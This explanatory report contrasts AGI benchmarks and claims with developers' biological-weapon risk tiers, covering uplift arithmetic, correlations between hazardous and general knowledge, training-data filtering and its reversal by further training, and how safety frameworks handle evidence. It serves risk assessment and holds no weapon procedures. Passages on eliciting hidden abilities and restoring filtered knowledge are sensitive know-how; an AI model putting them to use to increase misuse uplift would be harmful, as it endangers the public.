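Progress on a broader mix of tests was also fast, though less sudden. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-4 scores 126. Gemini 3 Pro reached 153 in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026. The leading score rose about 27 points in the 32 months after GPT-4, then 9 in less than seven months. No score on the index marks AGI, so it shows how fast models are improving but not how far they are from AGI.

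The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gives total AGI scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In October 2025, they thought a model was unlikely to reach 100% within a year.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

In March 2026, Google DeepMind proposed a more thorough way to compare AI systems with people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) argues that earlier benchmarks, including the one behind the AGI score, do not cover all of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Three of the researchers, including Morris, had also worked on *Levels of AGI*.

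Their framework covers ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

Testers would measure a system in three steps:

1. They give it a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent group should check them.
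2. They give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, they work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms.

The result is a profile of ten percentages. A system below the median person on even one faculty would have a significant weakness and would probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many settings. Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny even of a system at the 99th percentile on all ten, because no sample of people covers the full range of human ability.

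They also want to test a system together with its built-in tools, because people use it that way. Web search would then count as part of the system's ability, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues regard it as a way of hiding a weak memory. This choice could determine whether a model that forgets everything but keeps good notes counts as generally intelligent.

Burnell and colleagues illustrate the framework only with hypothetical systems. They found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests are also public, so models may have trained on the answers. They are working with academics on new tests. For now, researchers can use the framework to describe what evidence of AGI would look like, but not to determine whether a current model has reached it.

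### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

AI systems also began to solve famous open problems. In September, OpenAI released a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe how fluids move. De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that hundreds of solutions to other open questions followed in October.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers.

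These results would add nothing to the mathematics part of the AGI score, because its tasks go no further than calculus and GPT-5 already had all 10 points.

The results also came from different systems. An internal OpenAI model, more capable than GPT-6 Astra, produced the company's Navier–Stokes proof, and OpenAI used Astra to formalise and check it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) cautions against crediting one system with the combined results of several. This matters for any rating of Astra because a general ladder rates one system at a time.

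But the proofs may reveal something about the methods behind them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, argued that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his argument in full.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, took nearly the opposite view. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he pointed out that Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Biology, business and robotics have no equivalent, and answers in those fields are much harder to check.

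Marcus and Yudkowsky agree that AI makes the fastest progress where a computer can check the answer. They disagree about how far this progress will extend, and the proofs can't settle the question because they all come from mathematics.

### Who calls today's models AGI?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the best-known claim when the company launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. He told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When one asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) that Brockman was using "AGI" as a marketing term.

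Brockman was more direct in an interview: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society points out that neither named a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, has a clearer argument for his 2023 view that chatbots were already AGI. As Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas argues that a model has to learn a great deal about the world to predict the next word in any text, and that it can then attempt an open-ended range of tasks. He treats how well it does each task as a separate matter.

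Several people and groups deny that current models are AGI, and they cite different missing abilities:

- **Efficient learning.** Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who pioneered work on AGI, thinks that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet. It would read far less than people do and learn much better.
- **Creativity.** Ben Goertzel, another pioneer, told Musser that Astra did nothing he could not do himself, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.
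- **Independence.** Marcus argues that if AGI had arrived, Claude would not have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it to the Riemann proof.
- **Open-ended problems.** ARC Prize calls Astra's scores a major milestone but does not claim that the model is AGI. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

Some of these objections set a higher standard than the general ladders do. Goertzel is an expert, so a system could fail to surpass him and still match a well-educated adult. No mathematician had proved the Riemann hypothesis alone either, so Claude's need for guidance doesn't put it below human level.

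Bach's objection depends on whether the way a system acquires its abilities should count. Morris and colleagues rate only what a system can do, but the ARC Prize Foundation's definition of AGI requires a system to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

The foundation's own objection is harder to answer. Good results in a closed game may not carry over to an open-ended job. OpenAI's reported scores for Astra are also uneven. AGI Society lists 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

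Much of the dispute is about what "AGI" means. Morris and colleagues place the definition used by Agüera y Arcas at Level 1 of their ladder and the one in OpenAI's charter at about Level 4. A model between those levels is AGI by the first definition but not by the second, even if everyone agrees on what it can do.

### Why the tiers do not depend on this dispute

"Far from AGI" was a fair description of the first high-tier models. GPT-5 earned just over half the points on the AGI score, and Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model at the start of December 2025, failed most of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Whether the description fits the models of late 2026 is disputed. They score near the maximum on the ARC-AGI tests, but nobody has published the broader measurements that could show how much they still lack.

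Whoever is right, OpenAI would still have to decide separately whether a model belongs in its High tier for biology. A model could score 100% on the AGI scale by matching a well-educated adult in all ten abilities. Most well-educated adults could not help a novice make a biological weapon, so that score would not put a model in the tier. A model also doesn't have to reach AGI first, since GPT-5 entered the tier with a score of 57%.

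General progress doesn't necessarily change a model's tier either. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same High rating in biology that ChatGPT agent had. Even if everyone agreed that GPT-6.2 Astra was AGI, OpenAI would need evidence about biological weapons before moving it to Critical.

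## How can one hazardous skill be enough?

A model can enter a high risk tier while still weak at much of what a scale of general intelligence measures. Its tier is judged one hazard at a time and depends on what a novice could do with the model's help. The novice can supply abilities that the model lacks, and the possible harm is so severe that even modest help matters.

It is harder to say how far dangerous skill can separate from general ability in practice, because a model that is better at one is usually better at the other.

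### Most tasks or one hazard

Suppose a model scores 30 out of 100 in each of ten subjects, including biology. If its biology score rises to 90 and nothing else changes, its average rises only from 30 to 36. Its level in Levels of AGI also stays the same, because that depends on performance across most tasks. But a developer that checks for biological hazards might have to move the model to a higher risk tier.

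Epoch AI similarly warns that a highly specialised model can score low on Epoch's general index and still be very capable in its own field.

Chatbots are also uneven, though less so than the model in this example. Morris and colleagues thought that an uneven system could take on a larger role in the tasks it does well. In their scheme, an Emerging AGI can already work as a "consultant", which does a substantial part of a task when a person asks it to, and a good consultant may be all the help a novice needs with a difficult project.

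### What the person contributes

GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, a serious weakness in a system that has to work alone. It matters less when a person uses the model, because the person can remember yesterday's result and describe it in the next conversation. The person also does the physical work, keeps going after a failure and decides what to try next, so uplift depends on the person and the model together.

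Biosecurity experts told Anthropic that AI would contribute to the risk mostly by helping with long processes over many conversations. These processes require a lot of knowledge and skill and often fail, and many have at least one especially hard step. Anthropic therefore did not design its ASL-3 deployment measures to block every isolated fact that people can easily look up.

A search engine is a poor guide to an unfamiliar process. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points out that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading material, and that a website cannot help someone who gets stuck. A sufficiently advanced model could direct the person to reliable sources, explain hard-to-find practical know-how, and interpret their data, even if it could not carry out the project itself.

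The person matters less in cybersecurity than in biology. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* explains that a model can find a software flaw, write the code to exploit it and operate directly within digital systems. In biology, somebody still has to obtain materials and work in a laboratory. Much of the danger in cybersecurity comes from what the model can do by itself, so a model with little ability to act alone could be more of a concern in biology.

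But a person can only make up for a model's weaknesses if they have the missing abilities. A novice may be patient and good with their hands, yet unable to tell when the model is wrong. Subtle errors, like some in Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's answers, could then cancel out much of the model's help. The same model may therefore give a graduate student a lot of uplift and a beginner very little. SecureBio expects dangerous biological capability to emerge along a spectrum of uplift, not at a single clear threshold.

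### The comparison is with a novice

In a hypothetical example, a typical expert solves a laboratory problem 60% of the time, a novice with a search engine 10%, and a model 40%. Levels of AGI would place the model below Competent at this task because it does worse than the typical expert. The expert would do better to ignore the model's advice, but a novice who follows it could go from 10% to 40%, a fourfold improvement.

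Conversely, a model that recalls published facts better than any scientist gives a novice little uplift if they could easily have found the same facts online.

Testers therefore need to know how well people do without the model. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which describes a set of biosecurity tests for AI agents, recommends precisely specified human baselines so that readers can see what a new model adds to people's existing abilities.

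Experts are the wrong baseline for measuring a novice's uplift, though they are a common one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 models on a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens. The models scored between 48.3% and 61%, and the reference score for human experts was 31%. These models clearly know a lot, but working out how much they would help a novice also requires the scores of novices with ordinary tools.

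Developers worry about novices partly because novices far outnumber experts. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials.

### Why severity matters

Risk tiers exist because some kinds of success could be disastrous, but most scales of general intelligence don't give a task extra weight when success at it could be dangerous.

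Anthropic gives two reasons for its early focus on biology. A virus could spread far beyond an attacker's initial targets, while many other weapons have more local effects. Progress in biotechnology may also have made the necessary materials and equipment easier to get, so their scarcity offers less protection than it used to.

A small increase in the probability of an event can matter a great deal if the event would kill many people. If a model adds one chance in a thousand of an event that would kill a million people, the expected number of extra deaths is 1,000. If the event would kill ten people, the same increase adds an expected 0.01 deaths. The model's help is equally modest in both cases, but only the first would justify costly safeguards.

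Nobody has reliable figures for this calculation. Anthropic describes the danger as low-probability and high-impact, and says its staff debate how large it is and how well anyone can estimate it.

### A five-step example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a project has five steps, and the whole project fails if any step fails. A novice with ordinary tools has a 0.5 chance of completing each of four steps but only a 0.05 chance of completing the fifth. If the steps are independent, the chance of overall success is:

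0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0031

That is about 1 in 320. Now give the novice a model that helps only with the weak step and raises its chance from 0.05 to 0.5:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.031

The novice's chance of success is now about 1 in 32, ten times what it was, even though the model helped with only one of the five steps.

Next, suppose that one of the other steps is much harder than it first seemed, with only a 0.01 chance of success. The model can't help with this step. It still makes overall success ten times as likely, but the overall chance stays below 0.1%.

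| | Without the model | With the model | Ratio | Successes in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other four steps at 0.5 | 0.31% | 3.1% | 10 | From about 31 to about 313 |
| One of those four at 0.01 | 0.006% | 0.06% | 10 | From about 0.6 to about 6 |

The ratio is the same in both rows because it depends only on the step that the model improves. The absolute risk depends on every step and on how many people try. "Tenfold uplift" could describe either row, so a developer that reports only the ratio leaves out how large the risk is. A low chance of success doesn't prove that the model is harmless, since the model may have multiplied that chance by ten.

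It also matters which step the model improves. If the model made one of the 0.5 steps certain to succeed but left the weak step unchanged, it would only double the overall chance. One skill can therefore be enough if it removes the main obstacle and no other obstacle is nearly as hard.

The example allows only one try at each step, but a real person could try again. Someone with a 5% chance per try has about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 tries. A persistent novice who can recognise a failure might therefore get past the weak step without the model, and the model would mainly save them time and money.

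Much of the disagreement about AI and biological weapons is about which row is closer to reality. Peppin and colleagues emphasise that attackers usually need information at an early stage and would still face formidable practical barriers. They want researchers to analyse the whole chain of steps instead of testing only what a model knows about biology. Their 2024 conclusion that language models added no significant risk concerned much weaker models, but their argument for analysing the whole chain still applies.

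*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed the tests of eight developers and found that they hardly covered two obstacles, hands-on skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Such a laboratory is expensive and hard to set up secretly.

Ho and Berg nevertheless suspect that sceptics overstate the first obstacle, because expert virologists do not seem to rank hands-on skill far above other difficulties. They also note that many people already have access to suitable laboratories. If they are right, the first row may be closer to the truth, at least for some people.

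*ABC-Bench* recommends testing each step on a path to harm separately, so that researchers can estimate a model's chance of completing the whole path. This would be more informative than a single biology score. But computer-based tests cannot measure how well a novice would do the physical steps, and one very hard physical step could keep the overall chance close to zero.

### Do hazardous and general abilities rise together?

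*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave 26 chat models a general score that combined 12 benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense. It then compared each model's score with its results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

Ren and colleagues used rank correlation, which is 100% if two tests put the models in the same order and close to zero if the orders are unrelated. The correlation between general ability and hazardous knowledge was 87.5% for biology, 86.0% for cybersecurity and 81.1% for chemistry. (They print these figures with minus signs because they count more hazardous knowledge as less safety.) The correlation between general ability and GPQA, a graduate-level science test with no special connection to weapons, was 77.7%. WMDP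 therefore ranked the models much as another test of general ability would.

This result is limited because the models varied enormously in size and ability, and almost any two tests will rank a very strong model above a very weak one. Epoch AI warns of the same problem in its own comparison of 17 benchmarks, where the median rank correlation was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for tests of the same type and 0.68 for tests of different types, such as mathematics and coding.

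The other limit is WMDP itself. Ho and Berg think many of its questions resemble a science quiz more than practical laboratory work. The correlations therefore link general ability to hazardous knowledge, but not necessarily to the ability to help someone use it.

A more recent study found a similar pattern. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the chemical and biological knowledge of 12 commercial models from four families, released over 41 months, and found that hazardous knowledge rose within every family.

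SecureBio now combines its biology tests into a single index, using the same method as Epoch AI's general index. The tests include practical tasks, such as troubleshooting lab work and writing code to run lab machines. SecureBio reports that scores have risen clearly across generations of models, although some newer models score lower than older ones because they refuse more questions.

The link is not perfect, though. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single measure of general capability accounts for about half of the variation in benchmark scores. Some of the rest may be noise, but some could reflect models' different strengths. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, were much closer to each other in software than in biology.

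Even if a model's biological and general abilities were perfectly correlated, the model could cross a biological threshold for helping novices long before it matched an adult at everything else. Similarly, a child's height and shoe size rise together, but the child outgrows the smallest shoes long before reaching adult height.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

These correlations describe the models that developers have chosen to build. Researchers have changed what models learn to test whether a model can have general ability without hazardous knowledge.

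A language model learns from a huge collection of text, which usually includes scientific papers and books on biology. Developers can filter this text before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this filtering in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Some learned from the full collection, and others from versions without documents that seemed relevant to biological threats.

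The filter first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list, and then a small AI classifier judged whether each flagged document was about the unwanted subject. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main training set. The two-stage version used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with the biology part of WMDP. Anyone who always chose the longest of the four answers would score 46% on this test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also used a version in which the model could not compare the possible answers, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

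The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests of reading, common sense and 53 academic subjects outside biology. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore, requiring far more retraining on the removed subject than in models whose developers had tried to suppress it after training.

This is good evidence that a model can lack dangerous biological knowledge without being worse at most other things. But the models were small, and the unfiltered one got only about half of the WMDP biology questions right. The experiment can't show whether filtering would preserve a leading model's ability to do advanced science. It also doesn't show that developers can remove dangerous biology without losing some useful biology.

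Another difficulty is that the filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the test included a passage with the answer. They lacked the knowledge but could still understand and use it when it was provided.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can search for such a passage could also read it without the model, so the model might not add much. This is less reassuring when the model is better than a novice at research. In SecureBio's tests, ChatGPT agent's main advantage was in finding and comparing sources.

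Later work tries to remove dangerous material more precisely. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens (words or parts of words). Unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so deleting whole documents also removes useful text. According to a summary of their results in *DETER* (2026), which tests a related method, token filtering loses less useful knowledge than document filtering for the same reduction in unwanted knowledge. Its effect is also stronger in larger models, which is encouraging because those are the models that worry developers most.

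*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative to filtering, since any filter will miss some dangerous text or remove some useful text. The method keeps the dangerous text in the training data but confines what the model learns from it to a chosen group of parameters, which developers can then set to zero. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this removed knowledge of biology with less damage to other knowledge, including that of related subjects, than filtering did.

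Developers can also try to make a finished model "unlearn" a subject. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes one method that lowered WMDP scores and largely preserved general ability, but cautions that a lower score doesn't prove the dangerous capability is gone.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. Filtering the very large datasets used to train leading models is also expensive and prone to mistakes.

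Most leading developers already do some basic filtering, according to Rathi and Radford. SecureBio found that some of OpenAI's models reasoned well at a high level but had blind spots on topics with both peaceful and harmful uses. It still thought the models might help experts with sophisticated planning, perhaps because an expert can fill in what a model doesn't know.

### Specialised biological models

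Filtering produces a model with general ability and little dangerous knowledge, while some specialised biological models have the opposite profile. They work only with biological data, such as protein or gene sequences, and most could not write a letter or answer a history question. On the Levels of AGI scale they count as narrow AI, like AlphaFold, however well they do their one task.

Such models can help scientists develop medicines, but researchers worry that someone could use them to design more dangerous pathogens. As a precaution, the developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded many viral proteins.

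Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested how well data filtering works. They trained protein models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the data, and compared how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. The largest unfiltered model did this much better than the smallest. In filtered models, the same increase in size improved predictions only about 36% as much for viral proteins, though the margin of error was wide, and 99% as much for other proteins.

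Hazardous skill can therefore vary separately from general skill, even within a single branch of biology. But the protection from filtering did not last when Maiwald and colleagues trained the models further on the kind of data that had been removed. That is a serious weakness, because developers usually release these models for anyone to download and modify.

A specialised model may still be of little use to a novice. Peppin and colleagues argue that people need technical expertise to use these tools well and a laboratory to make anything they design. In 2024 they thought this limited the risk mainly to states and other sophisticated users. Ho and Berg suggest that language models may do more to spread abilities experts already have, while biological design tools may do more to increase the worst possible harm.

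The High and CB-1 thresholds concern help that novices get with known weapons, so they fit language models better than specialised design tools. Those tools are closer to the concern behind CB-2, which covers novel weapons. The two kinds of model could also work together. Peppin and colleagues mention that a language model could let people do computational biology in everyday language, which would reduce the expertise needed.

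### Does broad reasoning drive both?

Some of this evidence supports a different view, that hazardous skill is mostly a by-product of general scientific reasoning. Someone attempting a difficult biological project has to read papers, make plans and work out why something failed. A model that is good at these things will be useful in most sciences. On this view, scores for general intelligence and hazardous skill usually rise together because the same improvements raise both.

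Broad progress could matter as much as one special skill. If a model makes each of the five steps in the example 1.5 times as likely to succeed, overall success becomes about 7.6 times as likely. This may be closer to how language models improve. SecureBio reports that they are becoming more useful across the wider process that could enable misuse, not only at isolated tasks.

The filtering experiments count against the strongest version of this view, because they separated dangerous knowledge from general ability. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was given to them, which suggests that the reasoning needed to use it is much harder to separate from general ability.

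The "one hazardous skill" of a general model is therefore usually a combination of specialised knowledge and broader abilities.

The order in which a model gains its abilities matters too. Morris and colleagues warned that a system could be dangerous if it acquired strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. Its overall level would not reveal the danger, since a system with the opposite strengths could have the same level.

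Better ethical reasoning could make a model less dangerous if it helped the model recognise and refuse harmful requests. But the model could still be placed in a high risk tier, because developers also test what it can do without its safety training.

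## How does "cannot rule out" differ from showing an ability?

Risk tiers and scales of general intelligence treat missing evidence in opposite ways. Developers place a model in a risk tier, and apply that tier's safeguards, unless they can show that the model is below the threshold. A system reaches a level on a general intelligence scale only once it has shown the required performance. When the evidence is thin, a model can therefore be in a high risk tier and at a low level on the general scale, even if everyone agrees about its test results.

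### What the safety policies require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) states the rule-out standard most plainly. To keep a new model under the lighter ASL-2 safeguards, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold, barring surprising advances in techniques for improving finished models. If the company was "unable to make the required showing", it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

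This clause governs what Anthropic does, so it can apply to a model that Anthropic does not believe is dangerous. In a footnote, the company said it expected that for some time it might be unable to rule out the risk to its own satisfaction, even if its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

Under the clause, Anthropic would bring in the ASL-3 safeguards and test the model again to confirm that it did not need ASL-4, a stricter set planned for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. Anthropic therefore faced the same burden of proof at the next threshold. For Claude Opus 4, it ruled out the need for anything beyond ASL-3 but left open whether the model needed ASL-3 at all.

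Anthropic also evaluated its own argument. Its staff wrote a report arguing that the threshold was far enough away, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided whether the argument was good enough.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns the burden of proof less clearly. OpenAI's automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a tier. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence and can find that the model has reached the tier, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. The framework's section on these decisions gives no default classification for a model still in doubt after that research.

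OpenAI resolved the doubt about ChatGPT agent by choosing "to take a precautionary approach". The result was much the same as under Anthropic's clause, but OpenAI's commitment was weaker because it described a decision about one launch, whereas Anthropic had committed in advance to add safeguards if it could not make its case.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves a margin for doubt by using an alert threshold, which is meant to flag a model that might reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches this threshold, the company studies how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, usually centred on safeguards. Google DeepMind (2024) planned from the start to run its early warning evaluations often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. Google DeepMind (2025) added that it continues to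 apply some safeguards before that point as part of normal development.

As part of the response plan, Google may also move the alert threshold if it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. This is sensible when an alert comes too early. But Google would be changing the threshold after seeing the model's results, so outsiders would need to know its reasons to tell whether the change was justified.

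For help with known weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, current as of early December) now recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A developer can base that argument on good safeguards, even if the model has the dangerous ability. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and it would like third parties to judge the arguments.

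### What earns a level on a ladder

Morris and colleagues give a system a level if it has been shown to perform the required tasks at the required standard. The system does not have to be on sale or have replaced any workers. A critic can show that it falls short of the level by finding tasks that people can typically do but the system cannot do adequately.

One odd failure probably wouldn't keep a system from reaching a level, because the pass mark is likely to be below 100%. Morris and colleagues point out that people are inconsistent too. But a clear failure at something basic, such as learning new skills, could do so however well the system did elsewhere. In a risk assessment, by contrast, one unresolved hazard is enough to put a model in a tier, however harmless the model is in every other field.

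The two standards also differ in how they handle what hasn't been tested. Once a system has passed most of a benchmark, including new tasks the testers add, Morris and colleagues would assume that any remaining failures are too specialised or unusual to matter in practice. A developer trying to rule out a danger cannot assume this, because an attacker needs only one method that works. Anthropic therefore required a compelling case that it had not overlooked any threat model carrying substantial risk.

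### An invented trial

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer sets its threshold at threefold uplift. In a trial with 20 people, it measures an uplift of 2.0, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 4.5.

The interval shows how far off the estimate could be because of chance. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true uplift. Roughly, the results are compatible with any value inside the range.

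The threshold of 3 lies inside this range. The results are compatible with an uplift of 4.5, well past the threshold, and also with an uplift of 0.9, which would mean the model makes novices slightly worse (1 means no effect). The trial has neither demonstrated the ability nor ruled it out. The model therefore goes into the tier under the rule-out standard, even though under the demonstration standard it has not been shown to help novices at all.

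A possibility that has not been ruled out can still be unlikely. Someone who began with no view about the size of the uplift would conclude from these results that it has about a one in six chance of exceeding 3.

The developer then runs a larger trial, with 150 people. The estimate is again 2.0, but the interval is now 1.5 to 2.7. Precision improves with the square root of the number of participants, so 7.5 times as many people make the interval about 2.7 times narrower (measured as a ratio, because uplift is a ratio). The whole interval is now below the threshold of 3, and the chance that the true uplift exceeds it has fallen to about 1 in 300. The developer can remove the tier even though the model is unchanged.

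The second trial also provides the first good evidence that the model helps novices, since even the bottom of the interval is above 1. The developer removes the extra safeguards just as it learns that the model gives real uplift. This is consistent because the threshold was threefold uplift, not any uplift.

A trial's size largely determines which verdicts are possible. The table shows what the estimate would have to be in each trial, assuming the same precision as before.

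| Trial | Threefold uplift ruled out | Unresolved | Threefold uplift demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people | Estimate below about 1.3 | About 1.3 to 6.7 | Above about 6.7 |
| 150 people | Estimate below about 2.2 | About 2.2 to 4.0 | Above about 4.0 |

For most models, a small trial can't settle whether the model is dangerous, so the burden of proof determines whether safeguards apply. If the developer must rule out danger, an inconclusive trial leaves the safeguards in place, and a developer that wants to remove them has a reason to pay for a better trial. If safeguards required a demonstration of danger, the same trial would leave the model unrestricted, and the developer would have little reason to test further.

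The closest real case is Claude Opus 4, since Anthropic could likewise have lifted the ASL-3 safeguards if further tests had cleared the model. But real policies are vaguer than the example. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for "strong evidence" and a "compelling case" without specifying an interval or a level of confidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Readers often cannot tell how sure a developer has to be before it treats a danger as ruled out.

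A published interval can also be too narrow, which makes it too easy to conclude either that a model has an ability or that it lacks it. OpenAI calculated the intervals for ChatGPT agent's test scores by resampling the model's attempts at each question. This accounts for variation between attempts at the same questions, but not for all of the variation that comes from which questions are on the test. OpenAI warns that the method can understate the uncertainty when a test has very few questions.

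### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers use separate kinds of trial for these two burdens of proof. In a superiority trial, they try to show that a new treatment is better than an existing one. In a non-inferiority trial, they try to show that the new treatment is not worse by more than a margin they set in advance. They might choose the second kind for a drug that is cheaper or has fewer side effects.

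Suppose a trial finds that a new antibiotic and an old one each cure 85% of patients, and the researchers would accept a cure rate up to 10 percentage points lower for the new one. With 60 patients in each group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 13 points worse to 13 points better, so the trial hasn't shown that the new drug is better, or even that it is good enough. With 600 patients in each group, the interval shrinks to about 4 points either way. That shows the new drug is good enough, or "non-inferior", but not that it is superior.

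A developer that fails to show threefold uplift has not ruled it out, just as a trial that fails to show a drug is superior has not shown that it is equivalent. Demonstrating a dangerous ability is like a superiority trial in which the model has to beat the threshold, while ruling the ability out is like a non-inferiority trial with the threshold as the margin.

Carelessly run trials can also mislead. If many patients in a drug trial forget to take their tablets, the two drugs tend to look more alike. This hurts the new drug's maker in a superiority trial but can help it in a non-inferiority trial. Similarly, participants in an uplift trial who barely use the model lower the measured uplift and make the model look safer. A larger trial would narrow the interval around the measured uplift without correcting this error.

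### What a rule-out argument needs

Stelling and colleagues describe three ways to argue that a model is safe. A developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability (an inability argument), that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the ability (a control argument), or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm (an alignment argument). To rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, the developer needs an inability argument and has to answer several doubts about it.

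Weak elicitation is one reason a developer may be unable to rule out an ability. Success at a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails in testing may still be able to do it. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model could do in real use. To rule out an ability after failed tests, a developer must also be able to argue that an attacker would not do much better than its testers did.

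Anthropic required its testers to have enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers, and to consider the software tools, extra training and expert prompts they might use. In October 2024, it disclosed that some of its tests had fallen short of this by leaving out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or having the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk of substantially underestimating the model's abilities was low. Google cautions that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than a developer puts into assessing them, and concludes that its evaluations need to be conservative.

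Tests can also make a model look too capable. OpenAI points out that a model with web access may find the answers online and score well without solving the problems. A developer could then wrongly conclude that the model has the ability, but this mistake would not lead the developer to clear a dangerous model. Testers should therefore worry more about scores that are too low than too high, unless they are trying to prove an ability, when the reverse is true.

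A proxy test can rule out a dangerous ability only if it is easier than the real task, so that any model capable of the real task would also pass the proxy. Someone who cannot swim one length of a pool cannot swim the English Channel. Anthropic applied this reasoning to its thresholds for automated AI research, which it would consider ruled out if a model could not complete a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks on its own.

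A test that looks easier than a dangerous task may not measure a skill the task requires. Claude Opus 4 missed Anthropic's threshold on LAB-Bench because it was poor at interpreting figures. A novice using the model could describe the figures to it, so failing that part is weak evidence that the model could not help someone. To avoid a related mistake, Anthropic's policy required testers to explain each result and check that a low score reflected the model's ability and not a flaw in the test.

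A rule-out argument also has to remain true until the next assessment. In the invented trial, suppose better tools could raise the model's uplift by a further 20% before the developer tests it again. The top of the second interval would then rise from 2.7 to about 3.2, which is over the threshold. The developer would therefore need the top of the interval to be below 2.5 today, which would take about 260 participants instead of 150 if the estimate stayed at 2.0.

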